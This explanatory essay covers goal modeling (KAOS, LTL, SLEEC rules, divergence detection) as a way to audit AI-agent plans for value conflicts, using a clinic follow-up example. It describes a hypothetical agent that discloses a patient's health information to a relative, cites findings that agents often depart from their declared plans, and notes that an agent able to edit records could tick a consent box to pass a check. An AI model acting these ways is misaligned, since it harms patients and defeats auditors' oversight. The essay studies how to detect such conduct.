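# Detecting value conflicts in AI-generated plans with goal models

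## Goal models and AI-generated plans

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that determines what a system should do and for whom. In *Requirements Engineering*, Nuseibeh and Easterbrook describe it as discovering a system's purpose by identifying stakeholders and their needs, then recording those needs in a form that can be analysed. A stakeholder is anyone who stands to gain or lose from the system's success or failure, including the customer who pays for it, the staff who use it, and people who never use it but are affected by its results.

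Getting the purpose wrong is expensive. The computer scientist Axel van Lamsweerde cites an estimate that fixing a requirements error late can cost up to 200 times as much as fixing it at the start (*Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*). Many such errors come from stakeholders who want different things. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook point out that people's goals vary with their position, may conflict, and often go unstated because people find them hard to put into words.

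Modeling each party's goals, rather than just listing the features they ask for, can help engineers resolve conflicts. Van Lamsweerde's 2001 survey of the field, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering: A Guided Tour*, treats conflict as "the rule, not the exception" and traces it to goals. A feature is only one way of achieving a goal, so an engineer who knows the goal behind a disputed feature can look for another that serves it equally well, which may resolve the dispute.

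### The clinic example

Suppose a clinic asks an AI agent to follow up on every missed appointment. The agent, a program built on a language model, can look up records, place calls and send mail. The clinic's goal is to reach every patient who missed an appointment, so that the patient learns of it and can book again. The patients' goal is that nobody discloses their health information without their consent.

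Under plan A, the agent finds a relative's phone number in the patient's file, calls the relative, mentions the missed appointment and asks them to pass the message on. Under plan B, the agent sends the patient a sealed letter.

Neither goal mentions relatives, so a manager could easily approve both. The phone call creates a conflict because a relative who hears that someone missed an appointment at a psychiatric clinic, for example, learns something about that person's health. The letter also serves the clinic's purpose, and the relative learns nothing as long as only the patient opens it.

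### Goals, refinements and leaf goals in KAOS

KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied", is a goal-modeling method that van Lamsweerde and colleagues have developed since the early 1990s. Its basic unit is the goal, a statement of what a system and its surroundings should bring about, keep true or avoid. "System" here includes the people and devices around the software.

KAOS strictly separates goals from domain properties, which are facts about the world that hold regardless of what the system does. For example, "A relative who hears the message knows that the patient had an appointment" is a domain property. The distinction matters in practice because stakeholders can negotiate, weaken or replace goals, but not facts.

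A goal model is a graph that links each goal to the subgoals meant to achieve it. Engineers extend it downwards by asking how someone could achieve a goal, and upwards by asking why anyone wants it. A refinement is a set of subgoals that, with the domain properties, is sufficient for the parent goal. Van Lamsweerde gives three conditions for a set of subgoals G₁, …, Gₙ to refine a goal G correctly, given the domain properties Dom:

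- Completeness: {G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊨ G. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so in any situation where the subgoals and the domain properties hold, G holds as well.
- Consistency: the subgoals and the domain properties do not contradict one another.
- Minimality: if an engineer drops any one subgoal, the rest no longer entail G.

Completeness is the hardest condition for a refinement to meet. For example, "find the relative's number" and "phone the relative" do not together entail that the clinic reaches the patient. The refinement also needs "the relative passes the message on", which is easy to forget.

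A goal may have several alternative refinements, each sufficient by itself, and choosing among them is a design decision. Plans A and B would be alternatives under the same parent goal in the clinic's goal model. Refinement stops at leaf goals, which are specific enough to assign to one agent. In KAOS, an "agent" can be a person, a device or a program, so the AI agent is only one of several. A leaf goal is a requirement if the responsible agent is the software under design, and an expectation otherwise. For example, phoning the relative is a requirement on the AI agent, but passing the message on is an expectation about the relative, which no software can enforce.

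Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering: A Roundtrip from Research to Practice* (2004) reports that the method was used in about 20 industrial projects, including one for a hospital emergency service. Seven of the models contained between 56 and 640 goals, and a medium-sized project took three to eight person-months. That is far more work than generating a plan with a language model, which takes seconds.

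### Reading a temporal formula

Most goals concern behaviour over time, so their formal versions use linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states. A state is a snapshot of everything the model represents at one moment. A trace is a sequence of states, and is infinite in standard LTL. The two main operators are "always" and "eventually". "Always P", written □P, is true at a given moment if P holds then and at every later moment. "Eventually P", written ◇P, is true if P holds then or at some later moment.

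Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, use the example of a library that wants to satisfy every request for a book. Let P stand for "a borrower is requesting a book" and Q for "that borrower gets a copy". The goal is then

□(P → ◇Q), or "always (P implies eventually Q)".

A trace satisfies this formula if, for every state where P is true, Q is true in that state or a later one. States where P is false add no requirement.

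| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Every later state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the goal | neither | P | P | Q | neither |
| Violates the goal | neither | P | P | P | P |

In the first trace, the borrower asks for a book in state 1, waits, and gets it in state 3. In the second, the borrower waits forever. Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe how this could happen in a working library if somebody else takes each copy that comes back.

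A librarian watching the second trace could never declare the goal violated, because the book might still turn up tomorrow. KAOS therefore also has operators with deadlines. The formula ◇≤d P means that P holds within time d. For example, an ambulance goal in the same paper requires a crew to be on its way within three minutes.

Few people who write requirements know this logic, so KAOS offers four goal patterns, each named by a verb. In the formulas below, C is the condition under which the goal applies, T is the target, and ¬ means "not".

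| Pattern | Formula | A clinic goal of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | □(C → ◇T) | If a patient misses an appointment, the clinic eventually reaches the patient. |
| Cease | □(C → ◇¬T) | Once the patient has booked again, the reminders eventually stop. |
| Maintain | □(C → T) | While the clinic holds a patient's file, the file stays encrypted. |
| Avoid | □(C → ¬T) | While a patient has not consented, nobody discloses the patient's health information. |

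Maintain and avoid goals also have a weaker form that stops applying once another condition becomes true. KAOS papers usually write □(P → Q) as P ⇒ Q, where ⇒ means that the implication always holds.

Achieve and cease goals require action, while maintain and avoid goals only restrict it. An agent whose instructions contain only the clinic's achieve goal has a reason to try the phone and no restriction against it.

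### A plan as one refinement of a task

A plan consists of the subgoals and actions that an AI system proposes for a task. The proposal under test is to treat the task as a parent goal and the plan as one chosen refinement of it. Requirements engineers can already check whether a refinement's subgoals are enough to achieve the parent goal. They can also check for divergence, a conflict between goals that arises only in some possible circumstances, and for obstacles, possible conditions that make a single goal fail. If plans can be treated this way, an auditor could run the same checks on plan A before the agent dials.

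There is a historical reason to expect goal models to fit AI-generated plans to some extent. Van Lamsweerde notes that KAOS took its graphs of subgoals and alternatives from problem-reduction methods in artificial intelligence. Agents built on language models still break tasks down in much the same way. The agent in *TaReD* (2026), for example, splits a task into an ordered sequence of child tasks and then applies the same rule to each child.

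The closest precedent is Fairy, an agent that operates mobile phone apps. *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* (Sun, Yang et al., 2025) applies KAOS refinement during execution. Fairy's planner must be able to split a goal into alternatives or into subgoals that all have to succeed, and it must assign each new subgoal to a particular tool, service or other agent. When a subgoal is too vague to carry out, Fairy stops and asks the user. It beat the best competing agent by 33.7% on completion of users' requirements, so KAOS-style refinement is workable inside a running agent. However, the benchmark measures what the user asked for. In the clinic's case, the user is the clinic, so the score would not reflect the patients' wish for confidentiality.

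Some requirements engineers doubt that the older methods apply to AI agents. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) observes that KAOS and similar methods assume agents with explicit goals and hand-written reasoning, whereas prompts and tool descriptions shape what a language model does. *4D-ARE* (2026) adds that goal-oriented methods assume consistent behaviour, while language models are probabilistic. These are fair reasons not to build an AI agent from a KAOS model, but they matter less for an audit, because the auditor works on the plan as written and needs no theory of how the model produced it. The second objection also seems overstated, since van Lamsweerde's models include train drivers and passengers as agents, and obstacle analysis exists because people and devices do unexpected things.

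A more serious difficulty is that plans are often written in prose. Checking a plan is routine when someone has already specified the task formally. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 tasks written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation that lists the objects, the available actions, the starting state and the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's strongest model at the time of the tests, solved 245 of them, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner, and a validation program checked every plan. Nobody has written the clinic's task in PDDL, so an auditor would have to translate it first, perhaps with a language model, as in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), where a model turns a prose plan into a state-transition system and a set of LTL formulas for a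 model checker.

The translation can fail without anyone noticing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from prose into PDDL had the right meaning. The evidence for this figure is thin (the survey gives most of its main claims the lowest certainty rating), and current models may well do better. But the kind of error matters more here than the rate. If the translator takes "disclose" to cover only written records, the formula is still well formed, the checker runs, and plan A passes.

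Plans also change during execution. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans, gave each plan to a general-purpose executor that acts one step at a time, and checked whether the declared steps occurred in order. The share of runs that kept the order ranged from 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software repair tasks to 68% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one of two web benchmarks. Long plans were the least likely to be executed in order. On the other web benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the order in 39% of plans with four or five steps and in 6% of those with more than ten. The check allowed extra actions between the declared steps, so an agent that sent the letter and also phoned the relative could still count as having followed plan B.

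Executors that enforce the declared structure close much of this gap, as Oota and colleagues also found. Other agents revise their plans on purpose. *ReCAP* (2025) prompts the model to refine the remaining subtasks after it finishes each one, based on what it has just observed. Such an agent might start with plan B, see the letter come back undelivered, and then use the relative's phone number. Approval of the first plan would by then provide little assurance, and the auditor would have to check each revision.

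AI-generated plans differ most from goal models on sufficiency. In KAOS, a formal refinement carries an obligation to prove that the subgoals entail the parent goal. An AI-generated plan comes with no such proof. In *TaReD*, the parent task checks for success afterwards, using the actual results, which is too late if the phone call itself causes the harm. The difference is smaller in ordinary practice, since van Lamsweerde says that most of the industrial KAOS projects involved no formal analysis. Still, the engineers in those projects had refinement patterns that exposed gaps. In one train-control example, the first draft had two subgoals: the signal eventually turns to "go", and a train with a "go" signal eventually moves to the next stretch of track. A checking tool found a trace in which the train rolled back to the previous stretch before the signal changed, which pointed to a missing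 subgoal requiring the train to wait where it is.

Such gaps can hide value conflicts as well as cause a plan to fail. A plan that reads "find a contact number, then make sure the patient knows" leaves out who answers the phone, so the auditor must add that step before any check can find the disclosure.

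## Turning human values into goals that can be checked

A model checker is a program that tests a description of a system against a formula. It can determine whether a trace satisfies □(C → ¬T), which means that T is false whenever C is true. Confidentiality is not a formula, so somebody must first restate it as one or more goals that the program can check.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel divides this work into two steps (Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*). Conceptualization settles what a value means in general. Specification turns that meaning into norms for a particular setting, and the norms into design requirements. The result is a "values hierarchy", with values at the top and requirements at the bottom. For the clinic, one branch might read:

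- Value: confidentiality.
- Norm: the clinic shares a patient's health information only with people the patient has agreed to.
- Requirement: the AI agent does not mention an appointment to anyone except the patient, unless the patient's record shows consent for that person.

This resembles a goal model except at the top step. An engineer can try to prove that the requirements and domain properties entail the norm, but not that the norm entails confidentiality, because ⊨ holds only between formulas and confidentiality is not a formula. The top step is therefore a judgment, and a proof lower down cannot correct a mistake in it.

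The clinic might take "follow up fairly" to mean that every patient gets the same number of contact attempts, or that every patient has the same chance of hearing from the clinic. A program can check either goal but cannot decide which one the clinic should use. The choice matters because patients who often move house need more attempts to have the same chance, so a plan can satisfy the first goal and violate the second.

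### Conflicting values, conflicting goals and contested words

People use "value conflict" loosely, and an auditor needs to separate at least three situations.

In a value conflict in the strict sense, pursuing one thing that people care about makes it harder to achieve another. In Van de Poel's example, making a car lighter reduces its energy use but makes it harder to fit airbags and anti-lock brakes, so sustainability conflicts with safety. Such a conflict can arise without any disagreement between people, because a single designer can care about both values.

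A goal conflict is a relation between formulas. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that helps patients dress. One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request if the patient is not underdressed. Another forbids it from opening them within 40 minutes of a request. When a dressed patient asks, the robot cannot obey both rules, and a program can detect this without any information about why the curtains matter to people.

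People may also agree on a value and disagree about what the word means. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy and works out what each would require of a health app:

- Secrecy: other people do not know the information. The app should collect as little as possible and delete it after some time.
- Control: people decide what they share, with whom and for what purpose. The app needs a record of these decisions and a way to revise them.
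- Contextual integrity: information flows according to the norms of its setting, so a patient's doctor may have it and the patient's employer may not. The designers must establish those norms and build them in.

A value conflict need not produce a goal conflict, because designers can look for another adequate specification of the values, or for a new design that avoids the goal conflict. Plan B is such a design, although reaching patients and keeping their secrets still conflict as values.

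Goals can also conflict when they serve the same value. In another example from Feng and colleagues, the robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a patient's fall and must leave the patient within 15 minutes of calling. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, but its designers want it to stay for at least 30. All of these instructions plausibly serve the patient's welfare. A list of detected goal conflicts therefore doesn't reliably show which values conflict until someone traces each goal back up the hierarchy.

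Contested words are the hardest of these for a checker to expose, because the model contains only the definition its author chose, not the other party's.

### Softgoals and contribution links

An older approach represents a value as a softgoal, a goal with no sharp test for when a system has achieved it, so the value doesn't have to be treated as true or false. Softgoals are used in both the NFR framework (for "non-functional requirements", qualities such as security or speed) and i*, a language for modeling actors who depend on one another. A contribution link records whether a choice helps or hurts a softgoal, and how strongly. Analysts call a softgoal "satisficed" when the system meets it well enough.

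In *Security and Privacy Requirements Analysis within a Social Setting*, Liu, Yu and Mylopoulos apply this to Guardian Angel, a project on software agents that support patients and physicians. They refine privacy into confidentiality and then label each softgoal as satisficed, weakly satisficed, undecided, in conflict, weakly denied or denied. The labels depend on the links, and a "break" link is more severe than a "hurt" link. The analysis also traces harm between actors. In one model, an insurer's software does not protect privacy as a hospital system requires. The effect passes through the hospital system, a home computer and a handheld assistant before reaching the patient, Abby Kaye, who has no direct dealings with the insurer.

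An auditor could compare the clinic's two plans in the same way:

| Softgoal | Plan A: phone a relative | Plan B: send a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | hurts | helps |
| Prompt contact | helps | hurts |
| Certainty that the patient gets the message | hurts, since the relative may forget | hurts, since the patient may have moved |

This small table is useful because it gives confidentiality its own row, so a manager who prefers plan A has to accept the "hurts" there. But the entries are the modeler's opinions. If the modeler decides that telling a relative "hurts" confidentiality, the manager can weigh that against speed, but if the modeler chooses "breaks", the manager probably has to reject plan A. The notation offers little help in choosing between the two words. Softgoals are also better for comparing plans than for setting permissions, because they give the AI agent no clear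 instruction about whether it may dial.

### Rules with exceptions

Permissions are closer to what SLEEC rules cover. These rules are named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express, and they have the form "when this happens, then do that, unless …". Researchers call the "unless" part a defeater.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe how developers get from a value to such a rule. They first list what the agent can perceive and do. Together with ethicists, lawyers, users and others, they then choose a proxy for each principle, something observable that stands in for it. In their example, a home-care robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments, the proxy for autonomy is the person's assent, which the robot picks up by voice recognition.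 Two of the resulting rules are, in plain words:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds half a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by minute 2.5, while the fall rule forbids any call before minute 4. A model checker finds this conflict, and cutting the ban to one minute resolves it. A second check, using the method of Feng and colleagues, shows that the robot can never call for an unconscious person, because that person cannot assent. The repair restricts the ban to responsive people. The robot then needs a new ability to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise when no answer comes.

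The repaired rules pass both checks, but they do little to protect the person's autonomy. The fall rule forbids the call for only one minute after the fall, and no other rule forbids it later. A robot could therefore wait 61 seconds, make the call despite a lucid person's refusal, and still comply with every rule.

The order of a rule's exceptions also ranks values. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine SLEEC rules for a robot in a rehabilitation centre and enforced them while the robot ran, with negligible delay. One rule concerns a patient who is not exercising. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do. If they have physical problems, it suspends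 the session and alerts a nurse. The last exception that applies takes priority. The default and the encouragement serve the patient's benefit, the question serves autonomy and dignity, and the suspension serves dignity and the avoidance of harm. Anyone who disagrees with this ranking can point to the line they think is wrong, which is harder with softgoal labels.

### What a checker found in 233 rules

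Feng and colleagues reduce most of their checks to questions about sets of traces. Write L(Rules) for the set of all traces that obey every rule. Then:

- A rule is redundant if removing it from the set permits no new trace. The rule about opening the curtains within 30 minutes is redundant if other rules already make the robot signal at once and open them within 20.
- A rule is in "vacuous conflict" if no trace in L(Rules) ever triggers it, so that triggering it always leads to a violation.
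- A rule is in "situational conflict" if some possible history triggers it and no continuation of that history obeys all the rules. This is a close relative of divergence.
- The rules are too restrictive for a desired behaviour p if L(Rules) ∩ L(p) = ∅, where L(p) is the set of traces that contain p.
- The rules are insufficient against an unwanted behaviour c if L(Rules) ∩ L(c) ≠ ∅, so that an agent can obey every rule and still do c.

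Their tool translates the rules into first-order logic, passes them to a solver and highlights the clauses responsible for each problem. The team tested it on nine systems, including the dressing robot, a hospital triage system and a self-driving car that gives way to emergency vehicles. Eight people (an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers) wrote 233 rules in small groups. They reviewed the rules by hand before looking at the tool's findings.

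| Problem | Number found |
|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 |
| Redundancy | 8 |
| Too restrictive | 2 |
| Insufficient | 38 |

These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The table leaves out six further insufficiency findings, which the rule writers dismissed as spurious.

The manual review had probably removed the blatant contradictions, which would explain why the tool found none. The remaining situational conflicts were harder to see because each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three particular conditions out of the 20 to 33 that a system monitored. The tool took less than a minute per system.

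Insufficiency was by far the most common problem and turned up in all nine systems. In 60% of repairs, the groups added a rule. In these systems, the rules failed to protect a value more often because a rule was missing than because two rules clashed. A rule is missing in the clinic's case too, since an agent that has only the clinic's goal breaks no rule by following plan A. An insufficiency check would catch the disclosure, but only if someone has already written down "a relative learns of the appointment without the patient's consent" as an unwanted behaviour, because the solver cannot supply c itself.

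The people who wrote the study's rules also co-wrote the paper, although the team kept them apart from those who built the tool. The study had no control group, and its method deliberately leaves out one class of situational conflicts. Nobody knows how many problems the method missed. The study is good evidence that careful experts leave such problems in their rules, but it doesn't show much about what share of them a checker catches.

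Later work mostly makes the method easier to use. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an editor in which stakeholders write, check and debug their rules. The participants in 2024 had asked for suggested repairs, and *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to help explain and resolve the problems that a checker finds. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) expresses SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to a degree, which brings the rules somewhat closer to softgoals.

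### Values as the goals of a second agent

A rule checker compares rules with one another and ignores what the agent believes. Beliefs are central to a model of conflict that Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning*, developed for road traffic. Take two vehicles A and B with complete information, and let Φ_A and Φ_B be their sets of goals, written in LTL. They are in conflict if

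1. A would achieve Φ_A if B did what A requests,
2. B would achieve Φ_B if A did what B requests, and
3. they cannot achieve Φ_A ∪ Φ_B.

The first two conditions rule out cases where a vehicle has an impossible goal. Real vehicles have incomplete information, so the full definition considers every world consistent with A's evidence. If A's radar indicates a fast car behind it and its laser scanner indicates a slow one, A has to consider both possibilities. A may believe it is in conflict because no single strategy works in both worlds, and a message from the other car about its speed can then be enough to resolve the conflict.

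*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) extends this model to values. It adds an imaginary agent E, whose goals are A's own moral and social obligations. A value conflict is then a goal conflict between A and E. Unlike another car, E cannot get in A's way, so A can always ignore E.

In one of their scenarios, a self-driving car has the goals of a short travel time and no discomfort for vulnerable road users. It overtakes cyclists legally but closely, and the cyclists feel intimidated. The car cannot detect their discomfort, so it does not believe its goals conflict, although they do. Its designers may need to change only one of three things to remove the conflict: the car's beliefs (better perception of signs of discomfort), its actions (no close overtaking) or its goals (less weight on travel time).

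The same diagnosis applies to plan A. An AI agent may phone the relative because it has not worked out that the clinic's name reveals the patient's condition, or because it ranks speed above confidentiality. The call is the same in both cases, but the first requires adding the missing domain property and the second requires changing the agent's goals. Blocking calls to relatives would prevent the disclosure in either case, but it would also block calls that patients have agreed to.

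The traffic work is conceptual and includes no experiment. Rakow and colleagues also leave open what it means to uphold a value, given that A may sometimes disregard E. They suggest patterns, such as that environmental concerns should outrank driving efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled. This standard is reasonable for emissions, which add up over a journey, but it would be strange for confidentiality, because a clinic that keeps most of its patients' secrets still wrongs the patients whose secrets it reveals.

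### Does formalizing a value discard what matters in it?

A critic could point to the care robot, where autonomy was reduced to assent, then to the output of a voice-recognition system, and finally to a one-minute delay. The broader objection is that a formula covers only the situations its author thought of, while a value also guides people in situations nobody has listed. Calinescu and colleagues largely concede this. They cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and they treat the question of when a rule set is sufficient as an open problem.

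Writing more precise definitions does not necessarily help. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) had four language models sort each condition in a set of rules by whether a fixed procedure can settle it or it needs judgment. A duty to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days contains both kinds, since a fixed procedure can check the deadline but deciding what is "material" takes judgment. The models disagreed on 65% of the conditions in the EU's AI Act, 52% of those in guidance from FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, and 33% of those in a working AI agent's rules. When Rhodes gave the models a decision procedure with worked examples, they agreed more often, but their accuracy fell from 88.8% to 57.7%.

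The exact figures deserve some caution because most of these models are old and a language model assigned the reference labels for the real rules. But a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added did no better, classing 92% of the judgment conditions in the agent's rules as checkable.

The best reply to the critic is partial formalization. An auditor formalizes the conditions that a fixed procedure can settle, marks the others for a person to judge, and keeps both attached to the value they came from. A violation of the formula is then a reason to stop the plan, while a pass settles only the conditions that the formula covers. The critic is right about audits that treat the formula as a replacement for the value, but partial formalization does not need that assumption. Someone still has to decide which conditions to formalize, and the results above suggest that a language model should not do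 this alone.

### "No disclosure without consent"

For the clinic, the patients' goal becomes, for every patient p and every possible recipient r,

□(¬Consent(p, r) → ¬Disclose(p, r)).

Consent(p, r) means that p currently agrees to r learning p's health information, and Disclose(p, r) means that the clinic or its AI agent reveals some of it to r. To check plan A, the auditor needs two more facts. The first is a domain property, □(Tell(p, r) → Disclose(p, r)), which means that telling r that p missed an appointment always reveals health information. The second is that the patient's record contains no consent for this relative. Plan A includes Tell(p, r), so Disclose(p, r) follows while Consent(p, r) is false, and the plan violates the goal. Without the domain property, the auditor could not infer Disclose(p, r) from Tell(p, r), and plan A would pass.

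The formula captures a good deal of privacy as control. It names the recipient, so consent for a husband does not extend to a brother. It applies at every moment, so a patient who withdraws consent is protected from then on. Other cases come out wrong:

| Situation | Result | What the formula misses |
|---|---|---|
| The patient ticked a consent box without reading the text. | allowed | The consent was not informed. |
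| The agent gives the relative only the clinic's name and asks for a call back. | allowed | The relative can guess the rest. |
| The agent reads the patient's whole file to find one phone number. | allowed | Under privacy as secrecy, the agent should see as little as possible. |
| The patient agreed that an employer could receive appointment times, and the agent sends one for a psychiatric clinic. | allowed | The patient had other appointments in mind. |
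| A paramedic asks what medication an unconscious patient takes. | forbidden | The patient would almost certainly want the clinic to answer. |

Some of these problems can be repaired formally. Another domain property can cover what a relative infers from the clinic's name, and a separate goal can limit which parts of the file the agent opens. The paramedic's case needs an exception for emergencies in which the patient cannot respond, similar to the one for the care robot. A person has to judge whether consent was informed and whether it extends to a psychiatric appointment, and a partial formalization would refer those questions to one.

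Before relying on an automatic check of Consent(p, r), Rhodes also requires that the check read only fields the agent cannot write. The clinic's agent can look up records, and if it could also edit them, it could satisfy the formula by ticking the consent box itself.

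## Divergence: goals that clash only in some circumstances

Whether plan A violates the patients' goal depends on whether the patient has consented to the call. If an auditor uses a program to check whether plan A and the patients' goal can both hold, the program will report that they can, because it only has to find one trace that satisfies both. The auditor needs to know the circumstances in which no such trace exists.

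Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, introduced the term "divergence" for conflicts of this kind. The formula that describes the circumstances is a boundary condition. Later papers usually explain both with the controller of a water pump in a mine. The mine floods if the pump stays off for too long, but a running pump can ignite methane. The controller therefore has two goals:

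- No flooding: □(high → ○pump). If the water is high, the pump is on in the next state.
- No explosion: □(methane → ○¬pump). If methane is present, the pump is off in the next state.

The operator ○ means "in the next state". Many traces satisfy both goals, such as any trace where methane never appears. But if high water and methane occur in the same state, the pump must be both on and off in the next one. The boundary condition is ◇(high ∧ methane), which means "at some point the water is high and methane is present".

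### The three conditions in the definition

Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, restate the 1998 definition as follows. Let G₁, …, Gₙ be the goals, let Dom be the domain properties, and let G stand for "all the goals hold". The goals diverge if some formula BC meets three conditions:

- Logical inconsistency: {Dom, BC, G} ⊨ false. No trace satisfies the domain properties, the boundary condition and all the goals.
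- Minimality: if an engineer drops any one goal, some trace satisfies everything that remains.
- Non-triviality: BC is not just ¬G, the statement that at least one goal fails.

If a boundary condition did not have to make the goals logically inconsistent, harmless circumstances would count as boundary conditions. "The water is high at some point" would be one for the mine, although the controller can switch the pump on.

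Without minimality, the failure of a single goal would count as a clash between goals. For example, ◇(high ∧ ○¬pump) means that at some point the water is high and the pump is off in the next state. This contradicts the no-flooding goal on its own, so minimality rules it out because dropping the methane goal doesn't remove the contradiction. Minimality also rules out impossible circumstances, such as water that is both high and not high, which contradict every set of goals.

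Without the non-triviality requirement, an engineer could learn that the goals cannot all hold when at least one of them fails. This result is true of any goals and gives no information about the mine.

The definition is still in use. *ACoRe* (2023), a method for resolving conflicts, relies on it and on the same mine.

### Working backwards from a goal's negation

An engineer can find the mine's boundary condition by hand, starting from the failure of one goal and asking what would bring that failure about:

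1. Negate the no-explosion goal. This gives ◇(methane ∧ ○pump), so at some point methane is present and the pump is on in the next state.
2. Look for a goal or domain property that forces ○pump. The no-flooding goal does, whenever the water is high.
3. Replace ○pump with "high". This gives ◇(methane ∧ high).
4. Check the result against the three conditions.

The name for this procedure is regression. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also use it to find obstacles, the one-goal counterpart of divergence.

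For one patient and one relative in the clinic, the negation of the patients' goal is ◇(¬Consent ∧ Disclose). The domain property □(Tell → Disclose) lets the auditor replace Disclose with Tell and get ◇(¬Consent ∧ Tell). Plan A's subgoal □(Missed → ◇Tell) then supplies the cause of Tell, because it requires the agent to eventually tell the relative if the patient misses an appointment.

Here the auditor cannot just replace Tell with Missed. The plan sets no time for the call, and the patient might consent before the agent makes it. The boundary condition has to exclude that possibility:

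◇(Missed ∧ □¬Consent), or "at some point the patient misses an appointment and from then on never consents".

This formula meets all three conditions. The agent cannot carry out plan A for such a patient without violating the patients' goal. It can call if the auditor drops the patients' goal, or stay silent if the auditor drops the plan's subgoal. The formula also differs from ¬G, because an agent could violate the patients' goal by discussing a patient who never missed an appointment.

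Regression can also expose a missing domain property. An auditor who has left out □(Tell → Disclose) will reach Disclose and find nothing in the model that could cause it, which should prompt them to think about how disclosures happen.

### Three patterns from 1998

Regression takes some skill, so van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier worked out the boundary conditions in advance for three common combinations of goals. An engineer who recognises one of these combinations can look up its boundary condition.

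The most relevant here is the achieve-avoid pattern:

| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve goal | □(P → ◇Q) | Whenever P holds, Q eventually follows. |
| Avoid goal | □(R → □¬S) | Once R holds, S never happens again. |
| Domain property | □(Q → S) | Q always brings S with it. |
| Boundary condition | ◇(P ∧ R) | At some point P and R hold together. |

Suppose P and R hold in the same state. The achieve goal requires Q in that state or a later one, and the domain property means that S holds when Q does. But the avoid goal rules out S from that state on, so the two goals cannot both be satisfied.

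For the clinic, P is "the patient misses an appointment", Q is "the agent tells the relative" and S is "the clinic discloses health information". The patients' goal forbids disclosure only while consent is absent, but the pattern's avoid goal forbids S forever once R has held. The auditor can therefore define R as "the patient never consents from now on", so that the patients' goal entails the avoid goal. The pattern then gives ◇(Missed ∧ □¬Consent), the same formula that regression gives.

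The other two patterns cover cases where something a goal depends on goes away. They need two more operators. "A U B" (until) means A holds until B does, and B does eventually hold. "A W B" (weak until) is the same except that B may never hold, in which case A holds forever.

| Pattern | Goals | Boundary condition | A clinic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction 1 | □(P → ◇Q) and □(Q → P) | ◇(P ∧ (¬Q U □¬P)) | The clinic must call every patient who asks for a call, but only while the request stands. A patient withdraws the request for good before the clinic calls. |
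| Retraction 2 | □(P → (Q W S)) and □(Q → R) | ◇((P ∧ R ∧ ¬S) U (P ∧ ¬R ∧ ¬S)) | After a missed appointment, reminders continue until the patient books again, but only registered patients may get them. A patient leaves the clinic without booking, while the missed appointment is still open. |

The patterns give short, readable answers with almost no effort, but they work only for goals of the right form, and each pattern yields only one boundary condition. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues give an example of two goals that can diverge but match none of the patterns. The goals come from TCP, the internet protocol for reliable delivery of data. One is that after a packet is sent, no acknowledgement arrives until the packet does. The other is that after a delivery, the sender waits for the acknowledgement before sending again.

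### The tableau method

The 2016 paper was the first to automate detection for a broad class of goals. Its method builds a tableau, a finite graph that represents every trace satisfying a formula, and searches for ways a trace could leave that graph.

1. The program joins the domain properties and goals into one formula and splits it into what must hold now and what must hold from the next state on. For example, □f becomes "f now, and □f from the next state". ◇f creates two branches, "f now" and "◇f from the next state".
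2. It deletes each node that contains a proposition and its negation, each node whose successors are all gone, and each node with an "eventually" that no path can fulfil. If nothing is left, the goals contradict one another outright.
3. It collects the ways in which a trace could break the goals. A trace may reach a state that matches none of the surviving nodes, or it may stay inside the graph for ever without reaching a state that fulfils some "eventually".
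4. It writes each of these as a formula, usually with ◇ in front so that the formula covers the same event at any time. These formulas are candidates.
5. It tests each candidate against the three conditions with an LTL solver, a program that determines whether any trace satisfies a formula, and discards those that fail.

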